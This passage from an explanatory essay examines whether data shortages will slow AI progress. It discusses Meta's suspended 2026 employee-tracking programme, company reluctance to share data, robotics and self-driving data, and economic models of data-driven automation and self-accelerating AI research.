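In 2026 Meta tried something close to Davidson's plan on its own staff. The Model Capability Initiative, announced in April, would log the keystrokes, mouse movements and clicks of US-based employees and take occasional screenshots. A Meta spokesperson quoted in LeadDev's *Meta is watching workers’ clicks and keystrokes to train AI* (2026) said the company's models needed "real examples" of how people use computers. According to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, Meta's chief technology officer described in a memo a future in which AI agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review it.

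Many employees objected. They worried about passwords, immigration papers and credit card details, and some complained that the software drained their batteries and used up their home Internet allowance. Some also feared that they were training their replacements. Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees* reports that Meta laid off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce, in May. According to Quartz (2026), Mark Zuckerberg defended the programme at a staff meeting by arguing that AI models improve when exposed to skilled people at work. In June, Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and ask for exemptions, though Quartz notes that the company did not offer a broad right to opt out.

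Meta suspended the programme later that month, after an engineer discovered that people across the company could see the collected data, including private conversations (Mathur, 2026, *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired*). By then more than 1,800 employees had signed a petition against the programme. The suspension, reported on 22 June (Washenko, 2026, *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*), was still in force two months later. Meta says that taking part will be optional if the programme returns. It has not said whether it trained any model on the data.

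Meta owned the computers and employed the people, so it faced fewer obstacles than an AI company that wanted to record another company's staff. Even so, the programme lasted only about two months after Meta announced it. The failure was partly avoidable, since better security would have prevented the leak, and a company that paid volunteers might meet little resistance. But a company can lose months to leaks or staff resistance even when the training itself has no technical problems.

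Privacy law adds further limits. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the use of personal data for purposes other than the one it was collected for. European regulators are wary of employers relying on employees' consent, because staff may feel unable to refuse. A recording of a nurse or a lawyer also contains information about patients or clients, who have not consented. Davidson thinks these barriers are weaker than they look. In a footnote for Forethought, he says that companies already let cloud providers handle sensitive data, that a company can train a model inside its own systems, and that AI will become much better at removing protected details. He accepts that the law could cause real delays in heavily regulated industries.

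Companies also have commercial reasons to refuse. A manufacturer may be ahead of its competitors because its engineers know how to keep a difficult process running. If an AI company trains a general model on records of that work, every competitor can buy the same knowledge. AI companies that sell to businesses therefore promise never to train on customers' data, and Forethought says this promise is currently the winning sales pitch. Current contracts thus prevent AI companies from training on much of the deployment data that Reed expects to drive progress.

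### Deals that might unlock company data

Davidson proposes two kinds of deal. In the first, the AI company buys the secret outright, perhaps with its own shares. Knowledge worth $1 million a year to one manufacturer might be worth far more when AI applies it across the economy, so the buyer could pay more than the manufacturer expected to earn from it. In the second, which Davidson finds more convincing, the AI company trains a model on one company's data for that company's exclusive use, so competitors don't benefit from the data.

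Either deal could fail. A chief executive may prefer running a business to selling it, or may value the data more than the buyer does. Davidson, writing for Forethought, also gives an example in which every company has a reason to hold out. Three firms supply bread, butter and cheese for sandwiches, and each makes $1 a year. If all three sold their data to an AI company, the industry would make $9. If only two sold, it would make $5, and the firm that held out would take $4 of that because the others couldn't do without it. To persuade all three to sell, the AI company would have to pay each firm at least the $4 it could get by refusing. That comes to at least $12, more than the $9 the industry would make.

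A conditional contract would solve the problem in this example. If the sale went ahead only when all three firms signed, a firm that refused would keep earning $1 instead of getting $4, so an offer of $2 or $3 would be attractive. Real industries have hundreds of firms, and competition authorities might object to all of them selling to one buyer on shared terms. Davidson isn't sure the example is realistic.

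Exclusive deals avoid this problem, but they require an AI that can learn from less data. A medium-sized firm might employ 20 people in a given job. Recording them for four months would produce less than seven person-years of experience, which is enough only if the AI needs no more than about three times as much experience as a person. If it needed 100 times as much, it would have to learn from many firms at once, which would rule out an exclusive deal. The firm's staff would also have to cooperate in training their own replacement, and the firm would have to trust the AI company to keep the model separate.

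Davidson expects competition to overcome most of this reluctance, because once one firm in an industry adopts AI and cuts its costs, the others will soon have to do the same. This argument is good when applied to industries such as software or logistics, where customers can switch suppliers, but much weaker for public hospitals, courts or licensed professions. Davidson limits his one-year forecast to competitive industries.

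### Work that takes time to judge

Even with full permission, an AI company has to wait for results. Composer's users usually respond within an hour because most of their requests are short. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent as agents take on longer tasks. They also expect it to become clearer, because users will judge a complete result instead of a single edit.

Self-driving cars have one of the longest records of AI learning in the physical world. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven more than 270 million miles without a driver. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), the company's own analysis found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This suggests that AI can become much safer than people at a common physical job.

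But unusual situations still cause trouble for driverless cars. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo from its freeways after several cars entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars holding back traffic. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. A mistake in traffic can lead a regulator to stop the trips from which the cars would have learned, whereas an office AI that misreads an unusual request can usually try again.

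Serious accidents are also so rare that measuring how often they happen requires an enormous distance. A little over one person dies for every 100 million miles driven on American roads, so ordinary drivers would have been involved in roughly three deaths over the distance Waymo had covered. With so few expected deaths, a developer could not tell whether a software update had made them 20% less likely. The developer has to rely on near misses and simulations, and needs some way of knowing that these predict deaths.

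Robots need data from many different places. For *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) collected more than 40,000 demonstrations of simple tasks, such as pouring water, and ran over 15,000 trials on real robots. Success in new places rose roughly as a power law with the number of different places and objects in the training data. Beyond a certain point, extra demonstrations in the same place hardly helped. Using these results, four people collected enough data in one afternoon for robots to succeed at two new tasks in unfamiliar rooms about 90% of the time.

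An afternoon of data collection per task gives Davidson's view some support. But these were short tasks, and a cleaner or care worker does many of them, often in combination. A 90% success rate would also mean spilling one drink in ten. Lin and colleagues had to run thousands of physical trials to find out what worked, so testing added substantial time to data collection.

The robotics company Generalist AI reported training on a much larger scale in *GEN-0* (2025). It had used 270,000 hours of real manipulation, or about 135 working years, and was adding 10,000 hours a week, about as much as 250 full-time workers would produce. It found that models predicted the right movements better as the training data grew, again following a power law, and that small models stopped benefiting sooner than large ones. Davidson's 1,000 volunteers would produce only about two and a half times as much data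 as Generalist AI already had. Generalist AI's dataset did not produce a robot that could take over a whole manual job, so Davidson's plan depends on the better learning algorithm that he expects automated researchers to find first.

In laboratory science, AI may be producing ideas faster than people can test them. *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK. On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. The study concludes that the bottleneck is moving to later stages of research, such as testing and checking.

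The survey relies on scientists' own impressions, and a backlog can also grow because AI suggests many ideas that aren't worth testing. Still, the result is what one would expect if thinking became much faster while experiments stayed slow. More laboratories and robots would shorten the backlog by testing different hypotheses in parallel, but cells that need three weeks to grow would still take three weeks. If a line of research needs ten such experiments, each depending on the result of the last, it takes at least 30 weeks however many laboratories there are.

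### Learning from many jobs at once

Although deployment can cause delays, it could also make AI improve faster. Patel's "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" relies on copies of one AI pooling what they learn in many jobs, whereas a human consultant's lessons mostly stay with that consultant. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel describes Beren Millidge's suggestion that specialised agents go out to work while a central model regularly absorbs what they all learn.

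Ten thousand copies of an AI working for a year would collect 10,000 years of experience. A problem that a person meets once in a 40-year career would come up about 250 times. If this experience improved the AI and so attracted more customers, the AI would learn from still more work. Economists model this process by treating data as a by-product of production. On this view, a company with many customers might overtake one that kept its best models inside a data centre.

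Cursor's rapid updates are an early and limited version of this. One model learns from many programmers, and the updated model reaches all of them within hours. But each update changes the model's general behaviour only slightly. Patel uses "learning on the job" to mean spending months in one company, learning how its software works and who has to approve a change, which Cursor's model does not do.

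Patel also explains why such an explosion might slow down. The first 1,000 AI consultants would each learn a lot, the next 1,000 would learn less, and the millionth would seldom see anything important that all the others had missed. He suspects that improvement might follow a power law in the number of copies. Suppose, for example, the error rate is proportional to the number of copies raised to the power of −0.3. Going from one copy to 1,000 would cut errors about eightfold, say from 40% to 5%. Another eightfold cut, to about 0.6%, would take a million copies.

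In some jobs that second reduction would matter more than the first. An AI that gets 5% of prescriptions wrong is useless without supervision, and one that gets 0.6% wrong might still be too dangerous. In such jobs, large-scale deployment would be worthwhile even with steeply diminishing returns. But in jobs where people can easily correct mistakes, a few thousand copies might learn nearly everything that matters, and a company with a modest number of customers could keep up with the largest.

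Extra copies also can't speed up slow feedback. If the effects of a business strategy take two years to appear, a million copies can try a million strategies, but they all have to wait two years for the results. After two months the AI company would know little more than it did at the start, but after two years it would know far more than any human manager because it had tried so many different strategies.

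Pooling also conflicts with the deals that would persuade companies to share their data. If a manufacturer lets an AI learn its process only if the knowledge stays in the manufacturer's own copy of the model, the central model can't learn it. AI companies might be able to pool general lessons, such as how to recover from a software failure, while keeping each customer's secrets separate. But someone has to decide which lessons are general enough to share, and customers have to trust that decision.

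An AI company can pool what its models learn from its own research without asking customers for permission. The need for permission is therefore a much stronger reason to expect AI to spread slowly to other work than to expect AI research to be delayed.

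## Economic models in which production generates data

Economists have modeled the loop in which deployed AI generates data, improves and attracts more customers. The models show which assumptions lead to acceleration and which to a slowdown, and how AI research could accelerate while most other work does not. They do not predict when these changes would happen.

### Data as a by-product

In *A Model of the Data Economy*, Farboodi and Veldkamp (2026) study firms that use data to predict something that keeps changing, such as what customers want. A firm with *k* units of capital makes *k*^α units of its product, where α is below 1, so doubling the capital less than doubles output. Each unit of output provides *z* data points, so the firm collects *zk*^α data points in total. The data helps the firm predict the best way to make its product, and better predictions improve the product's quality.

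When a firm has little data, the data generated by production can lead to increasing returns. More data improves the product, which makes it worth producing more, and that generates more data. A new firm may therefore sell at a loss for a while, or even give its product away, because the data will be worth more than the money it loses.

The returns to data diminish later. Farboodi and Veldkamp measure a firm's knowledge by the precision of its forecasts, which is one divided by the average squared error. If each batch of data adds one unit of precision, the batch that raises precision from 1 to 2 cuts the squared error from 1 to 0.5. The batch that raises it from 100 to 101 cuts the error only from 0.01 to about 0.0099. The error can't fall below zero, and some events are unpredictable however much data a firm has. Farboodi and Veldkamp conclude that data used for forecasting cannot sustain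 growth by itself.

Knowledge also goes out of date, and well-informed firms lose a larger share of it. Suppose changes in customers' tastes add 0.1 to each firm's squared error every year. A firm whose squared error was 1 now has a squared error of 1.1, so it has lost about 9% of its precision (the inverse of squared error). A firm whose squared error was 0.1 now has a squared error of 0.2 and has lost half. The second firm has to keep collecting a lot of data to maintain its precision.

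Farboodi and Veldkamp make an exception for research. In another version of their model, better predictions permanently improve the firm's technology, and each year's improvement adds to the earlier ones, so data can sustain growth. AI research looks more like this version, because a better training method remains useful after the experiments that led to it are over. But Farboodi and Veldkamp assume that data from ordinary business can lead to such discoveries, and their model isn't evidence that it can.

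### Data that trains a replacement

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, apply the idea to AI that learns to do people's work. Their economy consists of a continuous range of tasks, and either people or capital can do each one. Capital here includes chips and robots. The output of task *i* is

*y_i* = ψ^L · *l* + ψ_i^K · *k*, where ψ_i^K = *f_i* · *D_i*^η.

Here *l* and *k* are the amounts of labour and capital used on the task, ψ^L is the output of a unit of labour, and ψ_i^K is the output of a unit of capital. *D_i* is the amount of data on the task, and *f_i* measures how useful data is for it. The exponent η lies between 0 and 1 and sets how quickly the returns to data diminish. Farboodi and colleagues use η = 0.2 in their simulations. At that value, ten times as much data makes capital about 1.6 times as productive at the task, and doubling its productivity takes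 32 times as much data.

In Farboodi and colleagues' model, each unit of output adds one unit of data on the same task, whether a person or a machine produced it. People who do the task therefore help train the machines that replace them. Farboodi and colleagues assume that the task itself stays the same, so this data never goes out of date, unlike the data in Farboodi and Veldkamp's model.

They base the formula for capital on the finding that a model's prediction error falls as a power of the amount of training data. To link error to economic output, they assume that productivity is one divided by the error, perhaps raised to some power. They rightly call this assumption substantial, because an AI that makes half as many mistakes might be twice as useful to a programmer who checks its work but still useless to a surgeon.

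### When automation becomes complete

In the simplest version of the model, data on one task does not help with any other. The outcome then depends on η and on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. If one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, the economy uses about σ% more of it relative to the other. When σ is high, more of one task can easily make up for less of another, but when σ is below 1 it mostly cannot, as in a hospital, which needs both nursing and bookkeeping.

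If σ is at most 1/η, capital eventually performs every task, whatever data the economy starts with. If σ is above 1/η and tasks differ enough in how well they use data, automation never becomes complete.

If two automated tasks use data equally well but one has 100 times as much data, the model's economy produces 100^(ησ) times as much of the data-rich task. With η = 0.2 and σ = 0.5, it produces only 1.6 times as much. The data-poor task then generates data almost as fast as the data-rich one, so its disadvantage shrinks. With the same η and σ = 5.5, the economy produces about 158 times as much of the data-rich task. The gap in data keeps growing, and capital concentrates on the tasks it already does well.

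With η = 0.2, automation stays partial only if σ is above 5. That seems too high for broad kinds of work, since a country could not, for example, replace most of its nursing with extra accountancy. But 0.2 is a value chosen for simulations, not an estimate, and if η were 0.5, the threshold for σ would be 2.

Farboodi and colleagues then let data on one task help with others. The data useful for task *i* becomes a weighted sum of the data on all tasks, where the weight *W*(*i*, *j*) is how much a unit of data on task *j* helps with task *i*. They prove that automation eventually becomes complete, for any σ and η, if every task can benefit from data on every other task, directly or through a chain of other tasks. For example, accounting data might help an AI with auditing. The AI would then do more auditing, and the auditing data might help it check whether companies follow regulations.

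The links in the chain can be weak, because the theorem concerns only where the economy ends up. So in this model, complete automation is possible even with the limited transfer between skills that researchers see today.

### Why the last tasks take so long

Complete automation could still take a very long time. When σ is below 1/η and the capital stock is fixed, the share of tasks that people do eventually falls in proportion to *t*^(−η/(1−η)), where *t* is the time since the start. With η = 0.2 the exponent is −0.25, so the share halves each time *t* grows 16-fold. If people did 20% of tasks after 10 years, they would do 10% after 160 years and 5% after 2,560.

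If the amount of capital is fixed, it can take over more tasks only by becoming more productive. The share of tasks left to people falls roughly in proportion to the rise in capital's productivity at the next task it could take over. That productivity grows only as the amount of data raised to the power η. As people concentrate on fewer tasks, they do more of each, so data on those tasks accumulates faster. This speeds up automation, but only slightly when η = 0.2.

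The result is very sensitive to η:

| η | Exponent of the power law | Total time since the start when people's share of tasks has halved |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.25 | 16 times the time elapsed so far |
| 0.5 | −1 | Twice the time elapsed so far |
| 0.8 | −4 | 1.2 times the time elapsed so far |

(With η = 0.5, for example, a share reached after 10 years halves by year 20.)

Farboodi and colleagues stress that people keep the remaining tasks because they can do them more cheaply than capital can, not because capital can't do them. The result is therefore not a forecast that AI will be unable to do these tasks for centuries. Wages in the model also adjust until everyone has work, so there is no unemployment and people always do some share of the tasks. In one of the simulations, automation rises steeply and slows down only after capital has taken over about 95% of tasks, by which time most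 of the economic change would have happened.

### A data-rich core

The long-run results have little bearing on the years most relevant to this question. For those years, Farboodi and colleagues divide the economy into a core with plenty of data, such as software and coding, and a periphery with little. Data on core tasks is very useful for other core tasks but helps little with peripheral ones. Capital takes over the core tasks first and may not take over the peripheral ones for a long time.

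They give two reasons for the wait. Little useful data reaches the periphery, and a productive core attracts capital. Capital moves into the periphery only once its productivity there, ψ_P, reaches a threshold proportional to ψ_C^((σ−1)/σ), where ψ_C is its productivity in the core. With σ = 2, a 16-fold rise in the core's productivity quadruples this threshold. Improvements in coding AI would then delay the automation of other work, because chips would earn more if used to write software.

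By the same formula, however, this delay arises only when σ is above 1. With σ = 0.5, a 16-fold rise in the core's productivity cuts the requirement to a sixteenth. The economy soon has more software than it can use without more of everything else, so capital becomes available for other work. If coding and the rest of the economy are mostly complements, the shortage of data is the only remaining reason for a delay in the periphery.

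### What growing capital changes

All of these results hold capital fixed. When households in the model can save and invest in more capital, output instead becomes infinite within a finite time, and people's share of tasks falls to zero at the same moment.

This happens because increases in data and capital now reinforce each other. Output is at least *D*^η times capital. Higher output adds to both data and capital, and eventually capital is at least some fixed fraction of data. Data then grows by at least ω*D*^(1+η) per year, where ω is a positive constant, so its percentage growth rate is at least ω*D*^η. Because this minimum rises with *D*, growth keeps accelerating. With η = 0.2, doubling the minimum growth rate takes 32 times as much data, but the economy collects each further 32-fold increase in less time than the last.

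Output would not become infinite in practice, because something the model leaves out, such as energy or the time that experiments take, would become scarce first. Farboodi and colleagues also prove this result only for an economy in which all tasks are alike. But it shows that steeply diminishing returns to data do not rule out acceleration if capital can also grow. A software intelligence explosion, in which the stock of chips hardly grows, is closer to the fixed-capital version of the model, while an economy building data centres and robots as fast as it can is closer to the explosive version.

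### What the model leaves out

The model in *Data-Driven Automation* has no synthetic data, so the only way to get data on a task is to do the task. Farboodi and colleagues mention simulated offices and experts who write training examples, but they treat paid expert data as a way to get started that matters less once capital can do the task. Synthetic data would add a source that does not depend on production. It has worked best in mathematics and code, so including it would probably speed up the core more than the periphery.

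They discuss better algorithms, but they assume that these help with all tasks equally, as cheaper capital would, and that algorithms do not improve over time. The slow finish depends heavily on the second assumption. In their equations, doubling capital's productivity at every task has the same effect as doubling the amount of capital. If better algorithms doubled that productivity every year, people's share of tasks would eventually fall by more than half each year (58% with η = 0.2) instead of following a power law.

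Sample efficiency is harder to fit into the model. Needing a thousandth of the data would be equivalent to having a thousand times as much, which makes a learner only about four times as productive when η = 0.2 (1,000^0.2 ≈ 4). Yet a thousandfold difference in sample efficiency might separate an AI that needs years of recordings to learn a job from one that needs weeks. The formula describes how today's models improve with more data, so it can't be used to test Davidson's claim that a new kind of learner would change how much data matters.

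The model is also too optimistic in assuming that every producer can use everyone else's data for free, since real companies often refuse to share it. Because sharing is free, producers in the model have no reason to consider how valuable their data is to others. In a simplified version without labour, Farboodi and colleagues find that when σ is below 1/η, a planner would initially put more capital into data-poor tasks than the market does, because the extra data would be valuable later.

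### The core feedback loop in AI research

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models AI research directly. Two of the nine economists who wrote it work at METR and said in a July note (METR, 2026) that they want to know whether to expect AI capabilities to accelerate.

Their model uses these symbols, some of which have a different meaning from those above:

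| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *A* | Algorithmic efficiency: one divided by the training compute needed to reach a given capability |
| *Ȧ* | The rate at which *A* improves |
| *C* | AI capability |
| *T* | Computing used for training |
| *E* | Computing used for research experiments |
| *K* | Computing used to run AI systems that do research |
| *D* | Data |
| *Y* | Economic output, or the revenue of one AI company |
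| ε(*X*, *Z*) | The elasticity of *X* with respect to *Z*: the percentage change in *X* caused by 1% more *Z*, with the other inputs fixed |

In the core feedback loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Past progress also affects research directly, usually by making further improvements harder to find. With the number of researchers and the amount of computing fixed, progress in algorithms accelerates if

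ε(*Ȧ*, *A*) + ε(*Ȧ*, *C*) · ε(*C*, *A*) > 1.

The first term is the direct effect of past progress, and the product is the core loop. If their sum is below 1, algorithms still improve, but their percentage growth rate falls over time. If it is above 1, the result is what Cunningham and colleagues call a self-sustaining acceleration. This acceleration may not last, because the elasticities can change as research goes on.

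Data is an input to capability in this model. If the supply of data is fixed and better algorithms can't make up for it, each further gain in algorithms will raise capability by less, and the loop will weaken. Cunningham and colleagues cite research on both sides. Some attributes most algorithmic progress to better data. Other research finds that most algorithmic progress has had the same effect as more data, in which case a fixed supply might not matter much.

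### Narrow and broad capabilities

The AI in the core loop must be good at improving algorithms but need not be good at nursing or law. Cunningham and colleagues therefore split capability into a narrow kind, *C*₁, which contributes to AI research, and a broad kind, *C*₂, which contributes to economic output. Only *C*₁ appears in the condition for algorithmic progress to accelerate.

Broad capability accelerates only if a further term is large enough:

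ε(*Ȧ*, *A*) + ε(*Ȧ*, *C*₁) · ε(*C*₁, *A*) + *d* log ε(*C*₂, *A*) / *d* log *A* > 1.

The new term is the percentage change in ε(*C*₂, *A*) when algorithms become 1% more efficient. It is negative if better algorithms do less and less for broad capability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first two terms add up to 1.3 and the new term is −0.5. Algorithmic progress then accelerates, because 1.3 is above 1. Broad capability still improves, but its growth rate falls because all three terms add up to only 0.8.

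This is a precise version of the view that a lab could speed up its own research and still lack the data for other work. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a shortage of data as one reason the new term might be negative, but they do not model the shortage, so they show only that the two kinds of capability could diverge. They think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term. They also note that a narrow system might discover a highly sample-efficient algorithm, after which broad capability could catch up quickly, which is essentially what Davidson forecasts.

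### Adding the rest of the economy

More capable AI also raises output, which pays for more chips and generates more data. When Cunningham and colleagues include these economic loops, the condition for a self-sustaining acceleration becomes

ε(*Ȧ*, *C*) · ε(*C*, *A*) / (1 − ε(*Ȧ*, *A*))
+ ε(*Y*, *C*) · [ε(*C*, *T*) + ε(*C*, *D*)]
+ ε(*C*, *A*) · ε(*Y*, *C*) · [ε(*Ȧ*, *E*) + ε(*Ȧ*, *K*)] / (1 − ε(*Ȧ*, *A*)) > 1.

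The first line is the core loop, adjusted for the direct effect of past progress. The second line covers output that makes AI more capable by paying for training compute and generating data. The last line covers output that pays for more research compute. The formula assumes that neither past progress in algorithms nor the loops on the second line would be enough alone to cause acceleration. It also assumes that 1% more output adds 1% more to the yearly growth in chips and data.

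This example uses invented numbers to show how the condition works. The core loop is 0.7, as it would be if ε(*Ȧ*, *A*) were 0.5 and ε(*Ȧ*, *C*) · ε(*C*, *A*) were 0.35. In the example, 1% more capability raises output by 0.5%, 1% more training compute raises capability by 0.4%, and 1% more data raises capability by 0.3%. The example also sets the last line to zero.

| Loops included | Calculation | Total |
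|---|---|---|
| Core loop only | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Core loop and training compute | 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Core loop, training compute and data | 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.3 | 1.05 |

In this example, neither a sealed lab nor a company that used its income only to buy chips would accelerate. Data from deployment raises the total above 1, so Patel's broadly deployed intelligence explosion could happen even though a software intelligence explosion could not. If the core loop were 1.1, the lab would accelerate without the other loops.

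The data loop is weaker if data grows more slowly than output. Suppose 1% more output produced only 0.5% more useful data, perhaps because new customers' work increasingly repeated what the AI had already seen. The data loop would then contribute 0.075 instead of 0.15, and the total would be 0.975. Companies' refusals to share data would weaken the loop only if they became more common as AI spread. If half of all companies always refused, useful data would still grow in proportion to output.

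The condition also doesn't show how quickly growth accelerates. With a total of 1.05, the acceleration could take months or decades. Cunningham and colleagues expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the core loop, and they focus on the core loop when they use real data.

### Is AI research already accelerating itself?

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the core loop by combining researchers, experiments and AI labour into a single quantity, research effort, and multiplying three numbers. The loop sustains an acceleration if the product is above 1.

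They start with the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that efficiency and effort both triple each year, which gives a return of 1. They then estimate how much better algorithms improve capability, which they measure with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combination of a model's results on many benchmarks. The index rises by about 6.5 points, they estimate, when algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). They have almost no direct evidence for the last number, which is how much research effort grows when the index rises by one point, so they work out how large it would have to be. Since 1/6.5 is about 0.15, each point, which is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8, would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

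They then compare this with a rough estimate of the actual gain per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster, but Anthropic's staff later said that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point (1.09^16 ≈ 4). Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI research is probably not yet in a self-sustaining acceleration, though they think the gain per point is rising.

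The 9% is probably too high as an average, because staff tend to overestimate such gains and their labour is only part of research effort. But an average since early 2025 can also hide a recent increase. Anthropic's staff later guessed a factor of 12 for the newest internal model, though METR gives this guess little weight. If both this guess and the earlier one were right, the factor tripled between the two models. That would be a rise of more than 15% per point if the models were fewer than seven or eight points apart.

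The conclusion also depends on the assumed rate of software progress. The threefold figure is an estimate for pretraining, while Ho's more recent guess for all of AI development is tenfold. With the tenfold figure and the same growth in research effort, the return to research would be about 2.1 (ln 10 / ln 3), and each point would have to add only about 7%. The observed 9% would then exceed the threshold.

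### The missing figures on data

The calibration has no separate term for data, but better data can still affect it through the estimate of software progress. A tenfold rate for all of AI development includes whatever companies gained from expert demonstrations and new RL environments. The lower threshold of 7% may be right if automated researchers can keep up those gains, but it makes acceleration look too easy if the gains depend on people outside the lab. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering pretraining text gives a one-time boost, but that companies may be able to keep expanding the supply of data for later training, partly by having AI design the environments.

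Nobody has estimated ε(*C*, *D*), the response of capability to data, in a form that could be used in the full condition. Spending would give a clue, because if a company divides its budget to get the most from it, an input's share of the spending shows roughly how much 1% more of that input adds. But Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of what AI labs spend on data. They ask companies to publish the figures, and suggest that researchers could meanwhile build partial estimates from data suppliers' accounts.

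The available press reports put spending on outside data at billions of dollars a year and spending on computing at tens of billions. If capability responded to data only a tenth as strongly as to computing, the data loop in the invented example would add 0.02 instead of 0.15, and the total would stay below 1. But this calculation could badly understate the importance of data because it leaves out data that companies get without paying, including the web and the records of their own customers and researchers.
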